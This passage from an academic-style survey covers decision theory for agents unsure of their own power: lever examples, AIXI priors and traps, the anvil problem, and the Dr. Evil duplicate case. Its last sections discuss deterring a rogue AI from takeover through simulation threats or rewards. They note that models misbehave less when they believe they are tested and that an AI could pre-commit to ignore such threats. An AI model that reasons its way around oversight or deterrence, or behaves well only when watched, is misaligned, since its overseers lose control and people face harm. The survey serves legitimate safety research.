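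Other people can be a better source of new acts than luck. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that learns of unforeseen possibilities from an expert's advice. A factored model describes each state by the values of several variables, which keeps large problems manageable, since twenty yes-or-no variables can describe more than a million states. Earlier methods of learning from experts assumed that the agent already had the concepts needed to understand the advice. Here, the expert can mention something the agent has no concept of, and the agent adds it to its model, though an expert can only pass on possibilities that somebody has already thought of. The agent found optimal policies in a problem with about a million states, compared with about a thousand in an earlier application of Halpern and colleagues' approach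 to robot movement, where exploring revealed useful motions by chance.

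## Beliefs about one's power that experience cannot correct

An agent sees only the consequences of the acts it performs. If a false belief about an act's consequences leads the agent to avoid that act, it never gets the evidence that would correct the belief, even if it knows the act is available.

In a simple example, an agent chooses at each step between a safe act, which gives a reward of 0.5, and pulling a lever. A good lever gives 1 per step and a bad one gives 0, and the agent assigns probability $p$ to the lever being good. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and taking the safe act forever has a value of 5.

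If pulling is irreversible, the agent gets the lever's payment at every step from then on. Pulling is worth $10p$, so the agent should pull only if $p$ is above 0.5. If it can go back to the safe act after one pull, a bad lever costs it a single step and leaves it with 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Pulling is then worth

$$10p + 4.5(1-p),$$

which is more than 5 whenever $p$ is above 1/11.

An agent with $p = 0.4$ will pull the reversible lever, which is worth 6.7 to it, and find out what it does. It will refuse the irreversible one, which is worth 4. Refusing is the right choice given its probabilities, but if that lever is good, the agent gets half of what it could have had. Its probability stays at 0.4 forever, because the safe act yields 0.5 whichever kind of lever is beside it. Psychologists study a related pattern in people and animals, called learned helplessness.

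Patience helps only with the reversible lever. For a discount factor $\gamma$, the threshold for that lever is $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which falls from 1/11 at $\gamma = 0.9$ to 1/101 at $\gamma = 0.99$, because one lost step matters less to a more patient agent. The threshold for the irreversible lever stays at 0.5 however patient the agent is.

The agent's choice depends on whether it thinks it can go back, which is also a belief about its power. An agent at 0.4 that wrongly thinks pulling the lever is irreversible won't pull it, so it will discover neither mistake. It would pull the lever if it thought it had more than a 0.37 chance of going back if the lever turned out to be bad.

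Overconfidence about the lever does get corrected, though perhaps too late. An agent at 0.6 pulls the irreversible lever, and if the lever is bad, the agent learns this at once but receives 0 forever. It is in a *trap*, a state from which it can never return to its earlier states. The explore move in Halpern and colleagues' model carried no such risk because it left the state unchanged.

A false belief can also become permanent after the agent has tried the act. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with the same payoffs, which can be pictured as a lever that may be dead at first and start paying later. The agent thinks it 50% likely that the lever will never pay and 25% likely that it pays from the start, and spreads the rest over later starting dates. Pulling once at the beginning is worth 5.875,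 which is better than never pulling. But if the agent pulls at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the lever will never pay rises to 102/103. Another pull is then worth at most 4.55, so the agent stops for good and never finds out if the lever starts paying at step 101.

### A prior that makes every departure fatal

One might blame these failures on a narrow set of hypotheses. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, has about the widest set there could be. At each step it acts and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and gives an environment $\nu$ the prior weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore starts with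 about a thousandth of the weight. The weighted mixture of them all is

$$\xi = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu,$$

and AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward under $\xi$, revising the weights by Bayes' rule as percepts arrive. No computer can run it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this the big crux, but also describes how AIXI serves as the upper bound in a formal definition of machine intelligence.

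If the world is computable, AIXI's hypotheses include it, so AIXI cannot have the kind of unawareness that the conservationist had with her moths. It can be misled only by the weights it gives those hypotheses, which depend on the programming language used to measure program length. For an agent that only predicts, the choice of language hardly matters, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for an agent that acts, the effect of this choice has no such limit.

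They start with any computable policy $\pi$, such as "never pull a lever", and build an environment $\nu$ around it. As long as the agent's acts match $\pi$, $\nu$ produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that $\xi$ does. At the first departure from $\pi$ the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. They then mix the two, with a small number $\varepsilon$ to set the proportions:

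$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Every environment in the original mixture still has some weight in $\xi'$, so $\xi'$ is a legitimate prior for AIXI and corresponds to a different choice of language. Leike and Hutter call it the *dogmatic prior*.

The initial weights of $\nu$ and $\xi$ are in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to what the agent saw. While the agent follows $\pi$, both hypotheses assign the same probability to everything it sees, so the ratio never changes. The probability of the punishing environment therefore stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is 10/11 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

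Value here is the discounted average reward per step, which lies between 0 and 1. A departure from $\pi$ earns 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.09. Following $\pi$ is worth the same under both hypotheses. If that is more than 0.1, the agent sticks to $\pi$, as it would if $\pi$ took a safe act that yields 0.5. It can depart only when following $\pi$ is worth very little. Until then it treats every departure as world-ending, at least for its own rewards, and never tries one to see whether the damage is bounded.

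A corollary shows that for every computable policy, there is a prior that makes AIXI do almost exactly as well as that policy in every environment. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps carries less than 1% of the total weight, so a prior that makes AIXI copy the policy for 44 steps brings its value to within 0.01 of the policy's. There are only finitely many histories of that length, so one can choose $\varepsilon$ small enough to make AIXI follow the policy on all of them. This holds even for foolish policies. If the task is to predict bits, AIXI can be made to get only a third of them right, when random guessing would get half. There is also a prior, and a matching measure of intelligence, under which doing nothing is nearly the most intelligent policy.

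The threat does not work on every agent. An agent that cares only about the next reward has no reason to fear getting zero reward forever, and AIXI with such a short horizon succeeds at prediction. Leike and Hutter make another exception for worlds that are *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, if the agent's horizon also grows without limit. An agent that considers only ergodic worlds has no hypothesis in which hell is permanent.

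These proofs show that bad priors exist, but not that a sensible designer would choose one. Leike and Hutter call the languages used to build these priors unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory test for a natural language, and the obvious one, that programs should be easy to translate, does not clearly exclude these. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a program for the ordinary language needs at most 4 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. Translating in the other direction takes roughly as many bits as describing the ordinary language, the policy and $\varepsilon$, which is not many if the policy is simple. The lever example also shows that a prior need not be bizarre to have this effect, since 60% confidence that an irreversible lever is bad was enough.

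Leike and Hutter also construct an opposite error, for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Under their *indifference prior*, the agent believes that a separate coin toss at each step decides whether its buttons are swapped. Pressing "pull" is then as likely to mean "don't pull" as "pull", so every act has the same expected result and the agent's believed reach is empty. Seeing what happened at one step doesn't help the agent predict the next. This prior is more contrived than the dogmatic one because its shortest program must be longer than the agent's whole life.

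### Agents that try everything

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration, and the usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would by maximizing its own expected value. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. An agent that assigns "good lever" a probability of 0.4 has a 40% chance of drawing it, and therefore pulling the lever, in each interval before the first pull. Nothing it sees during that time changes its probabilities, so it has a 92% chance of pulling within five intervals. If the lever is good, pulling it corrects the agent's false belief.

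Thompson sampling is guaranteed to be weakly *asymptotically optimal*, assuming only that the prior gives the real environment some weight. This means that in every computable environment, with probability 1, the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero when averaged over time. The strong form of the guarantee requires the gap itself to shrink to zero. If the lever is bad and irreversible, an agent that has pulled it is stuck with 0 a step but still counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from that position.

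Cohen and colleagues prove that strongly asymptotically optimal agents generally end this way. They assume that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum. An event, such as the agent's destruction, is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps, would have at least a fixed chance of causing it. For such an agent, any given event either happens or stops being accessible, with probability 1.

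The proof reverses the dogmatic prior. Suppose the agent tries some sequence of acts a few times and then never again, although it keeps having the opportunity. Imagine an environment exactly like the real one, except that one more try would bring maximal reward forever. A program could generate this environment, so the guarantee must hold there too. Since the agent never makes that extra try, it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way. But in the imagined one it keeps getting less than the maximum reward available, so it is not optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore try, infinitely often, every sequence it keeps having the opportunity to try. If each try of a dangerous sequence has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a hundred tries is 37%, and of surviving a thousand, about 0.004%.

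The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, such as those that use Thompson sampling, because destruction need only stop being *regularly* accessible. All existing methods that achieve either guarantee try everything, even if there is a heaven.

Under this theorem, an agent can escape destruction only by losing the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. They concede that the word would be silly for a chess program, which cannot destroy itself anyway. It suits an agent in the physical world, which could use almost any useful ability, even holding a pen, to destroy itself. The theorem does not specify when either outcome will occur, and it applies only to agents that must do well in *every* computable environment, including ones where jumping off a cliff brings eternal bliss. A designer could reasonably accept an agent that does well in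 fewer environments. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he could never find out.

AIXI avoids this fate because it is not asymptotically optimal. It may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues think is reasonable. But if it stops exploring, it may keep the false beliefs that Leike and Hutter describe. In a world with traps, no agent can be sure both of learning everything it can do and of surviving.

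Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to have a mentor do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, normally takes the action with the highest expected reward, but sometimes hands control to the mentor and watches what happens. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more from it. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. In simulations of a simple environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

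The proof assumes that the real environment is computable, that the mentor's actual policy is among those Mentee considers, and that Mentee cares little about what happens beyond some fixed horizon. Safety also depends on the mentor not doing the terrible thing. If the mentor pulls the irreversible lever, that settles the question for the agent at 0.4, but the risk is the same as if the agent had pulled it, unless the mentor knows something about levers. If the mentor never pulls it, the agent's belief doesn't change, and the guarantee still holds because Mentee has done as well as its mentor.

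The mentor could instead veto dangerous acts, which would interfere less with a capable agent. Cohen and colleagues doubt that this is enough in complicated settings. They argue that a person might never perform some disastrous sequence of acts simply because it is unfamiliar, and might fail to recognise the danger for the same reason when a machine begins it. Other researchers allow an agent to take only acts that it can probably undo. This works if the agent is right about which acts those are.

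### An agent outside its own world

So far the agent has been able to describe the disaster it fears or risks, but AIXI has trouble describing a disaster that happens to AIXI itself. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels, like someone playing a video game. Real agents are *embedded*, made of the same stuff as the world they act on. None of AIXI's hypotheses can contain AIXI, because each is an environment that a program could generate, and no program can run AIXI.

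*Anvil Problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's conclusion that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". He argued that AIXI cannot conceive that an event in the outside world might change its own computations.

AIXI can, however, represent one kind of death. An environment program may stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the agent's probability of dying at that step, since an agent that receives no percept cannot act again. They prove that AIXI treats death exactly like a trap where the reward is 0 forever.

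Fixing the value of death at 0 means that shifting every reward by the same amount can change whether the agent chooses to die. If a pull is certain to kill the agent, pulling is worth 0 and the safe act 5, so the agent leaves the lever alone. Subtracting 1 from every reward should make no difference, since the rewards keep their order and spacing. But the safe act is now worth −5 and death is still worth 0, so the agent pulls. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to general utility functions and re-examines what follows from treating the shortfall as a chance of death. One of its tools is the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that does not require probabilities to add up to one.

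Martin and colleagues also show that AIXI becomes more confident of its safety each time it survives a risk. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its lever is harmless and that each pull has a 10% chance of killing it. If it survives ten pulls, its probability that the lever is deadly falls to 0.26, and after fifty to about 0.005, even if the lever is in fact deadly. These probabilities are accurate across many agents. If half of a thousand agents had deadly levers, about 674 would survive ten pulls, and 174 of those, or 26%, would have deadly levers. But experience can only mislead an agent whose lever is deadly, because the only observation that would be evidence of the danger is its own death, which it can't survive to learn from. If an agent never pulls its lever, its estimate of the danger doesn't change.

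What AIXI really cannot represent is damage to its own choosing. For a lifetime of $m$ steps, it evaluates its options by

$$\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_1+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}),$$

where $a$, $e$ and $r$ are acts, percepts and rewards. Each "max" is a later choice, and the formula takes for granted that AIXI will make it in the best way. Imagine a lever that pays 1 once and then returns the agent to a choice between the safe act and a worthless one. The pull also damages the machine, so that it picks the worthless act ever after. With the same discount factor as before, AIXI values the pull at 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 and prefers it to the safe act's 5. The pull really brings 1. Hedden's professor, who declined to write an article because she knew she would put it off, was better placed, since she could predict her own later conduct.

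AIXI could avoid the mistake if it believed that, after a pull, the environment would ignore its choices and give it no reward. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that AIXI is unlikely to believe this before it is too late. A program that reproduces all of the agent's experience so far and then switches to endless death is longer than one that continues as before, so it has less prior weight. Punishing the agent whenever it approached a cliff would not be enough either, because it might suspect that a large reward lay at the bottom, or notice that the punishments came from a trainer and stopped when the trainer was away.

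Commenters on the dialogue replied that children also need supervision to survive, and that AIXI could learn a good deal from partial losses. If it ran on machines in several places and one broke, it would notice that it could no longer see or act there. One commenter reports that Hutter does not expect the problem to matter in practice, because an agent with a camera would watch its own body and build a model of it. These replies seem right about behaviour, but an agent could learn to protect its hardware this way without ever having the idea that its choices depend on that hardware. *Anvil Problem* also mentions a proposal to redefine what AIXI does after acts it would not have chosen. If engineers tampered harmlessly with its circuits, such an agent could notice that its arm had not done what it decided, and infer what an anvil would do.

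### Putting the agent into its own model

More recent theory tries to include the agent in its hypotheses from the start. The most direct way is to predict the agent's acts by the same rules as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this variant joint AIXI and find that it can fail at an easy task. In an environment where each percept just repeats the agent's last act, like a lamp that is on exactly when the switch is, the predictor never settles on the rule after certain sequences of acts. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to one fixes this for every deterministic environment. No program could produce the sequences that cause the failure, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce them.

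In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues present a fuller framework. Their agent has beliefs about whole *universes*, each containing both the agent and its surroundings, so it is uncertain about itself as well as about the world. To include universes that contain such agents, they enlarge the set of hypotheses using an idealised device that can answer questions about programs that themselves use the device. If the prior gives the real universe some weight, the agent's predictions converge to the truth along the path it takes. The agent must also give every act some probability, because otherwise it could not predict what would follow from that act.

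In this framework the agent's own act counts as evidence about the world, which can change what it does with an untried lever. Let the agent again give probability 0.4 to an irreversible lever being good. Suppose it also thinks that agents like itself pull in 90% of the universes where the lever is good and in 30% of those where it is bad, perhaps because their designers knew about the lever. On the supposition that it pulls, the probability of a good lever rises to

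$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3} \approx 0.67.$$

This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the agent pulls. An agent that updated only on its percepts, the causal alternative that Meulemans and colleagues considered and set aside, would stay at 0.4 and refuse. If the designers did know, the first agent has overcome a false fear without any experiment, but if it is wrong about its designers, it has reasoned its way into a trap.

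The framework does not solve the anvil problem. Meulemans and colleagues say they leave out the possibility that the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy. When their ideal agent plans, it replaces its predictions of its own acts with the best acts available, so it too would value the damaging lever at 5.5. An older proposal by Orseau and Ring allows for such damage, because in its most extreme version the agent is just a stretch of bits in the memory of the machine that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that the proposal rests on too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence.

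Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant that Wyeth and Hutter also discuss, comes closer. It plans one step ahead and predicts its later choices instead of assuming they will be the best, so in principle it could expect to choose badly after a pull. If it gives probability $d$ to the damage, the pull is worth $1 + 4.5(1-d)$, and it pulls only if $d$ is below 1/9. An agent that puts $d$ at 0.2 will leave the lever alone, and since it can test that estimate only by pulling, it will never find out if the lever is harmless to it.

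## Plans that may never reach the real world: duplicates and simulations

An agent may know its own mind and exactly what a lever does, but not whether the lever in front of it is the real one. The power company's operator had this problem when she could not tell the control room from its replica. Philosophers mostly discuss the problem through a stranger case, which Elga introduced in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004).

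Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, ready to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF), which he knows never issues false or misleading messages. The PDF tells him that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put it in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences always match Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the same message. The PDF will treat Dup well if he goes through the motions of surrendering within ten minutes, and will torture him otherwise.

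The PDF cannot reach the bomb, and it has not threatened Dr. Evil, who does not care what happens to duplicates. But he does care about himself, and the threat applies to him if he is Dup. Before the message came, he could have told himself that he knew who he was, and that a duplicate who thought the same would just be unlucky. Elga argues that after reading the message, he should be equally confident that he is Dup and that he is Dr. Evil, and should surrender.

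### Why the split should be even

The argument starts with a simpler case. O'Leary is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00 he remembers no earlier waking, but the same would be true at 2:00, so he should be unsure what time it is. Similarly, Dr. Evil can't use his memories of growing up as a young evil mastermind to work out whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, because Dup has them too. He can trust them as a record of Dr. Evil's childhood, but not as evidence that the childhood was his own.

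Elga uses *centred worlds* to say how unsure such people should be. A centred world is a possible world (a complete way things might be) with one individual and one time marked as "me, now". Two centred worlds are *similar* if they share the same possible world and the marked individuals could not tell their situations apart. Elga's indifference principle is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence, or degree of belief.

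Without the condition that they share a possible world, you would have to think it as likely as not that you are a brain in a vat, which Elga calls absurd. Whether the world contains any such brains is an ordinary question, and you can reasonably think it very unlikely. The principle applies only if you already believe that someone else is having your experiences. Elga borrows an example from Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats and notices that the program feeding them their experiences is called "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If there are many of these brains, he should be confident that he is one of them.

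Elga defends the even split with a story in which researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep, and the two wake up in indistinguishable states. Let $x$ be the credence that Al, on waking, should give to being Al. Suppose the researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and duplicate him whatever the result. The coin has nothing to do with who he is, so $x$ should stay the same.

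In a last variation, called Coma, the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Elga holds that this person's credence in heads should still be 10%, because he already knew that someone would wake up feeling exactly like this however the coin landed. If the person could trust his memories of being Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads. Al could then predict the night before that whoever woke up would be sure of heads, even though tails was nine times as likely.

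By Bayes' rule, someone who learns that he is either Al with heads or the duplicate with tails should give heads a credence of

$$\frac{0.1x}{0.1x + 0.9(1-x)}.$$

This equals 0.1 only if $x$ is one half.

### Whether to launch

Suppose the PDF has made $N$ duplicates and threatens them all in the same way. Let $D$ be the value to Dr. Evil of destroying the Earth and $T$ the disvalue of being tortured, and let surrendering be worth 0 whoever he is. His credence in being the real Dr. Evil is $1/(N+1)$, so launching is worth

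$$\frac{D - NT}{N+1},$$

and it beats surrendering only if $D$ is greater than $NT$. With $D = 100$, $T = 180$ and one duplicate, launching is worth −40 and he should surrender. If the torture were only as bad as 60, he would launch against one duplicate and surrender against two.

If Dup launches anyway, he carries out a world-ending plan that has no effect outside the laboratory. If the real Dr. Evil surrenders, he gives up a plan that would have worked. The PDF has changed what he believes he can affect, but not what his button does.

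The calculation simplifies by assigning zero value to both kind treatment by the PDF and defeat, and by crediting Dr. Evil with destroying the Earth only if the bomb he launches is the real one. But he and Dup are in the same state at every moment, so each can expect the other to decide as he does. Suppose Dr. Evil treats his own decision as evidence, as Meulemans and colleagues' agents do, and wants the Earth destroyed no matter who does it. If he decides to launch, he can be confident that the Earth is doomed whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup. Launching is then worth $D - TN/(N+1)$. With one duplicate, this is 100 − 90 = 10, so he should launch. With two, it is −20, so he should surrender. If he thought the torture was no worse than the destruction was good, he should launch regardless of the number of duplicates.

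Elga is not entirely comfortable with his conclusion, because it means the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling the battlestation with brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and each set to suffer torture if it surrendered. With $M$ such brains, launching is better whenever $D$ is greater than $(N-M)T$, so in the example one brain is enough to cancel the PDF's one duplicate. The PDF could respond by making thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil could respond with millions of brains.

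Elga argues that Dr. Evil can trust his memory of making the brains without concluding that he is not one of them, because the memory is good evidence of what Dr. Evil did but not of who is remembering it.

### Must he split his confidence evenly?

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that the story about Al assumes what it is meant to prove. When Al wakes in Coma, he no longer knows who he is, and he has learned that whether he is Al is perfectly correlated with the coin. Suppose he would otherwise have been 90% confident of being Al. The formula then gives heads a credence of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or one half. His credence in heads stays at 10% only if he started with his confidence split evenly between being Al and being the duplicate, and every other starting split is equally consistent.

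Elga suggested to Azhar and colleagues by email that the claim about Coma could be assumed without argument, provided that people find it credible for reasons other than already accepting indifference. Azhar and colleagues agree that this would remove the circularity, but they do not find the claim credible on its own. The point about Al's predictable relief gives it some support, but that point is mainly a reason not to trust one's memories completely, and a much weaker reason not to be 60% confident of being Al.

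Another argument for indifference starts with a case in which you are certain that you are not a simulation, then moves by small steps to cases in which you should be almost certain, and so on. *Against Self-Location* (2024) replies that your certainty in the first case may rest on the impersonal fact that no simulation could have experiences like yours. If so, that certainty does not require you to be nearly certain that you are not a simulation in cases where some simulations do have such experiences.

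In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects to assigning Dr. Evil any exact credence about who he is. A roulette player does not know where the ball will land, but has good reason to give each slot 1 chance in 37. Nobody has a comparable reason to put an exact number on the chance of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Following the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, Weatherson calls the first case risk and the second uncertainty, and argues that the indifference principle wrongly treats uncertainty about who one is as risk.

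This also gives Weatherson a different answer to Coma. Suppose Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this, but knows nothing about horses. She then hears Mack celebrating a win. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so her probability that it landed on 2, which was exactly one in six, becomes as vague as her probability that horse 2 won. In Coma, one's probability for the coin toss likewise becomes as vague as one's probability of being Al.

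Weatherson would represent Al's state of mind by a range of probabilities. Using the same range for being Al and for being the duplicate, such as 0.4 to 0.6 or 0 to 1, treats the two possibilities alike without giving either a probability of exactly one half.

Weatherson also argues that indifference can lead to incoherent results. In his example, Dr. Evil is now the torturer, and he tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture him on a six. On any other number he will release him, make two duplicates of him as he was when he came in, and repeat the offer, with a single roll deciding for both. He will double the number of duplicates each round until a six comes up. For any given Odysseus the chance of torture seems to be one in six. But the total number of Odysseuses will be 1, 3, 7 and so on, and the number tortured will be 1, 2, 4 and so on, which is always more than half. Indifference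 therefore makes the probability of torture more than one half for every possible total, though the die makes it one sixth. The conflict arises only if the rolls might go on forever, even if the chance of this is zero. Dr. Evil's own predicament avoids this problem because it involves a known, finite number of duplicates, so the worry about risk and uncertainty matters more for him.

With one duplicate and the earlier values, these views lead to the following results. Surrendering is always worth 0.

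| View | Credence in being the real Dr. Evil | Value of launching |
|---|---|---|
| Elga | 0.5 | −40 |
| Weatherson, narrow range | 0.4 to 0.6 | −68 to −12 |
| Weatherson, wide range | 0.2 to 0.8 | −124 to 44 |
| Azhar and colleagues, if he starts out confident | 0.9 | 72 |

Dr. Evil should surrender at every probability in the narrow range. With the wide range, expected value alone does not settle what he should do. He would surrender if he went by the worst case, but he could launch under a rule that allows any act that comes out best at some probability in the range. Azhar and colleagues think the even split is a reasonable default and agree that he ought to surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. But they think he can stay 90% confident and launch without contradicting himself. Surrender is therefore sensible but not logically required. The brain race also matters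 much less, because neither criticism requires him to lower his confidence as the number of brains grows.

### Making a hostile AI doubt where it is

In 2007, on the SL4 mailing list, Rolf Nelson proposed a similar threat against a hostile AI. He imagined a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places. It has read the whole internet and is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone as a side effect.

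Nelson's plan was to promise publicly, years in advance, what people would do if they ended up with a friendly AI rather than a rogue one. They would have the friendly AI build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations, and run it up to the moment of decision. If the copy tried to destroy humanity, they would switch it off before it finished its calculation, and if it held back, they would let it finish. A real rogue AI would have read the promise and could not be sure it was not the copy. Nelson gave the plan a low but non-zero chance of success.

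Suppose a real takeover would give the AI a 99% chance of finishing the calculation, while sparing humanity would give it a 90% chance, whether it is the original or a copy. If a copy's takeover achieves nothing and the AI gives probability $r$ to being the original, its chance of finishing is $0.99r$ if it attacks and 0.9 if it doesn't. It should attack only if $r$ is above about 0.91, so a 10% suspicion that it is a copy is enough to stop it.

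The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name *anthropic capture*. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning about one's place among observers, not to the company.) Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, notes that Bostrom had in mind an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals. Nelson's example shows why, since a takeover there adds only nine percentage points to the AI's chance of success. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would gain a universe of them by taking over in reality, and few simulators would offer it that much. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) makes this objection, arguing that a system may expect to do best by ignoring the simulation hypothesis as it pursues its goal.

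Nelson's plan also differs from the PDF's in that Elga's principle does not cover it. Dr. Evil and Dup live in the same world, but the copies of the rogue AI exist only if humanity succeeds in building a friendly one, and the original exists only if humanity fails. The AI is therefore comparing two possible worlds, and Elga rejects any automatic even split between possible worlds. Suppose the AI thinks humanity had a 20% chance of succeeding. If having more copies does not make a world more probable, the AI should assign a probability of 0.2 to being a copy, however many copies people promise to run. That is already enough for the AI with the calculation. If each possible copy counts as much as the original, a hundred copies raise the probability to 0.96.

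The AI must also guess what its simulators want. Habdank cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that anyone who suspects they are in a simulation has some reason to think less about the future, to be more amusing to watch and to worry less about other people. Habdank's own proposal is to train AI systems on a worldview in which the universe is a simulation run for the sake of humanity's development, and in which the simulator might end the run if humanity came to harm. The AI cannot hide anything from the simulator. In this scheme a harmful plan that would gain the AI $G$ is irrational whenever

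$$pqL > G,$$

where $p$ is its credence in the worldview, $q$ the probability that the plan would make the simulator intervene or end the run, and $L$ the value it puts on the run continuing. With $G = 10$, $L = 1{,}000$ and $q = 0.5$, the AI needs a credence above only 0.02. An AI that gives the worldview no credence is not deterred at all, as Habdank acknowledges.

There is some evidence that language models behave better when they think someone is watching. In stress tests of 16 models that Habdank cites, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. But in a test, a model can expect an examiner to disapprove of misbehavior. A model that believes nothing around it is real can instead lose a reason to be careful, as with the AI systems that attacked real computers while calling them simulated.

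Hostile agents could run simulations too. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this danger for an AI whose job is to predict what its cameras will show. If the AI thinks its data may come from a simulation, a future hostile AI could influence its predictions by running many simulations of it and choosing what happens in them. One hope is that the predictor will never represent this possibility, because doing so doesn't help it in training. But a designer who wants anthropic capture to restrain an AI would need the AI to represent the possibility that it is in a simulation.

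### An offer of ten planets

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replaces Nelson's threat with a reward and asks for much less in return. Matolcsi proposes that if humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and spreads through the universe, it should use a small part of its resources to simulate civilisations that are about to build AI. If an AI takes over in one of these simulations and leaves the people on its Earth alive and free, the simulators give it ten real planets to use as it likes, as long as it does not torture sentient beings. If it harms the people on its Earth, it gets at most a server to run on.

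Suppose an AI that wants paperclips puts probability $s$ on being in such a simulation and $1-s$ on being in the real world. If it spares humanity, it gains ten planets in a simulation and loses one in reality, where it can still take the rest of the universe. Sparing humanity is better if

$$10s > 1-s,$$

or if $s$ is above 1/11. This removes most of the difficulty about ambitious AIs, because the real AI has to give up only one planet.

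Matolcsi also requires the AI to change its own code so that it will never harm the people on Earth, and to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. As it expands through space, it may become nearly certain that it is real, since nobody would bother to simulate so much, but by then it can no longer go back on the deal.

An AI that spared the Earth might give up more than one planet, because the fastest way to start expanding might be to use all of the Earth as a factory. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach. That is about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Even if rival aliens were also taking territory, Matolcsi puts the annual loss at no more than one part in a hundred million, and thinks future people would have enough resources to make up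 for it.

### Reasons an AI might not give way

An early objection to Nelson's plan was that the AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world. Anyone who simulated the AI would find that it had already done this, and would gain nothing by threatening it. Dr. Evil would also want to commit himself in advance. Before the message arrives, he is sure he is real and does not care about duplicates, so he would gladly put the launch on a timer he could not stop.

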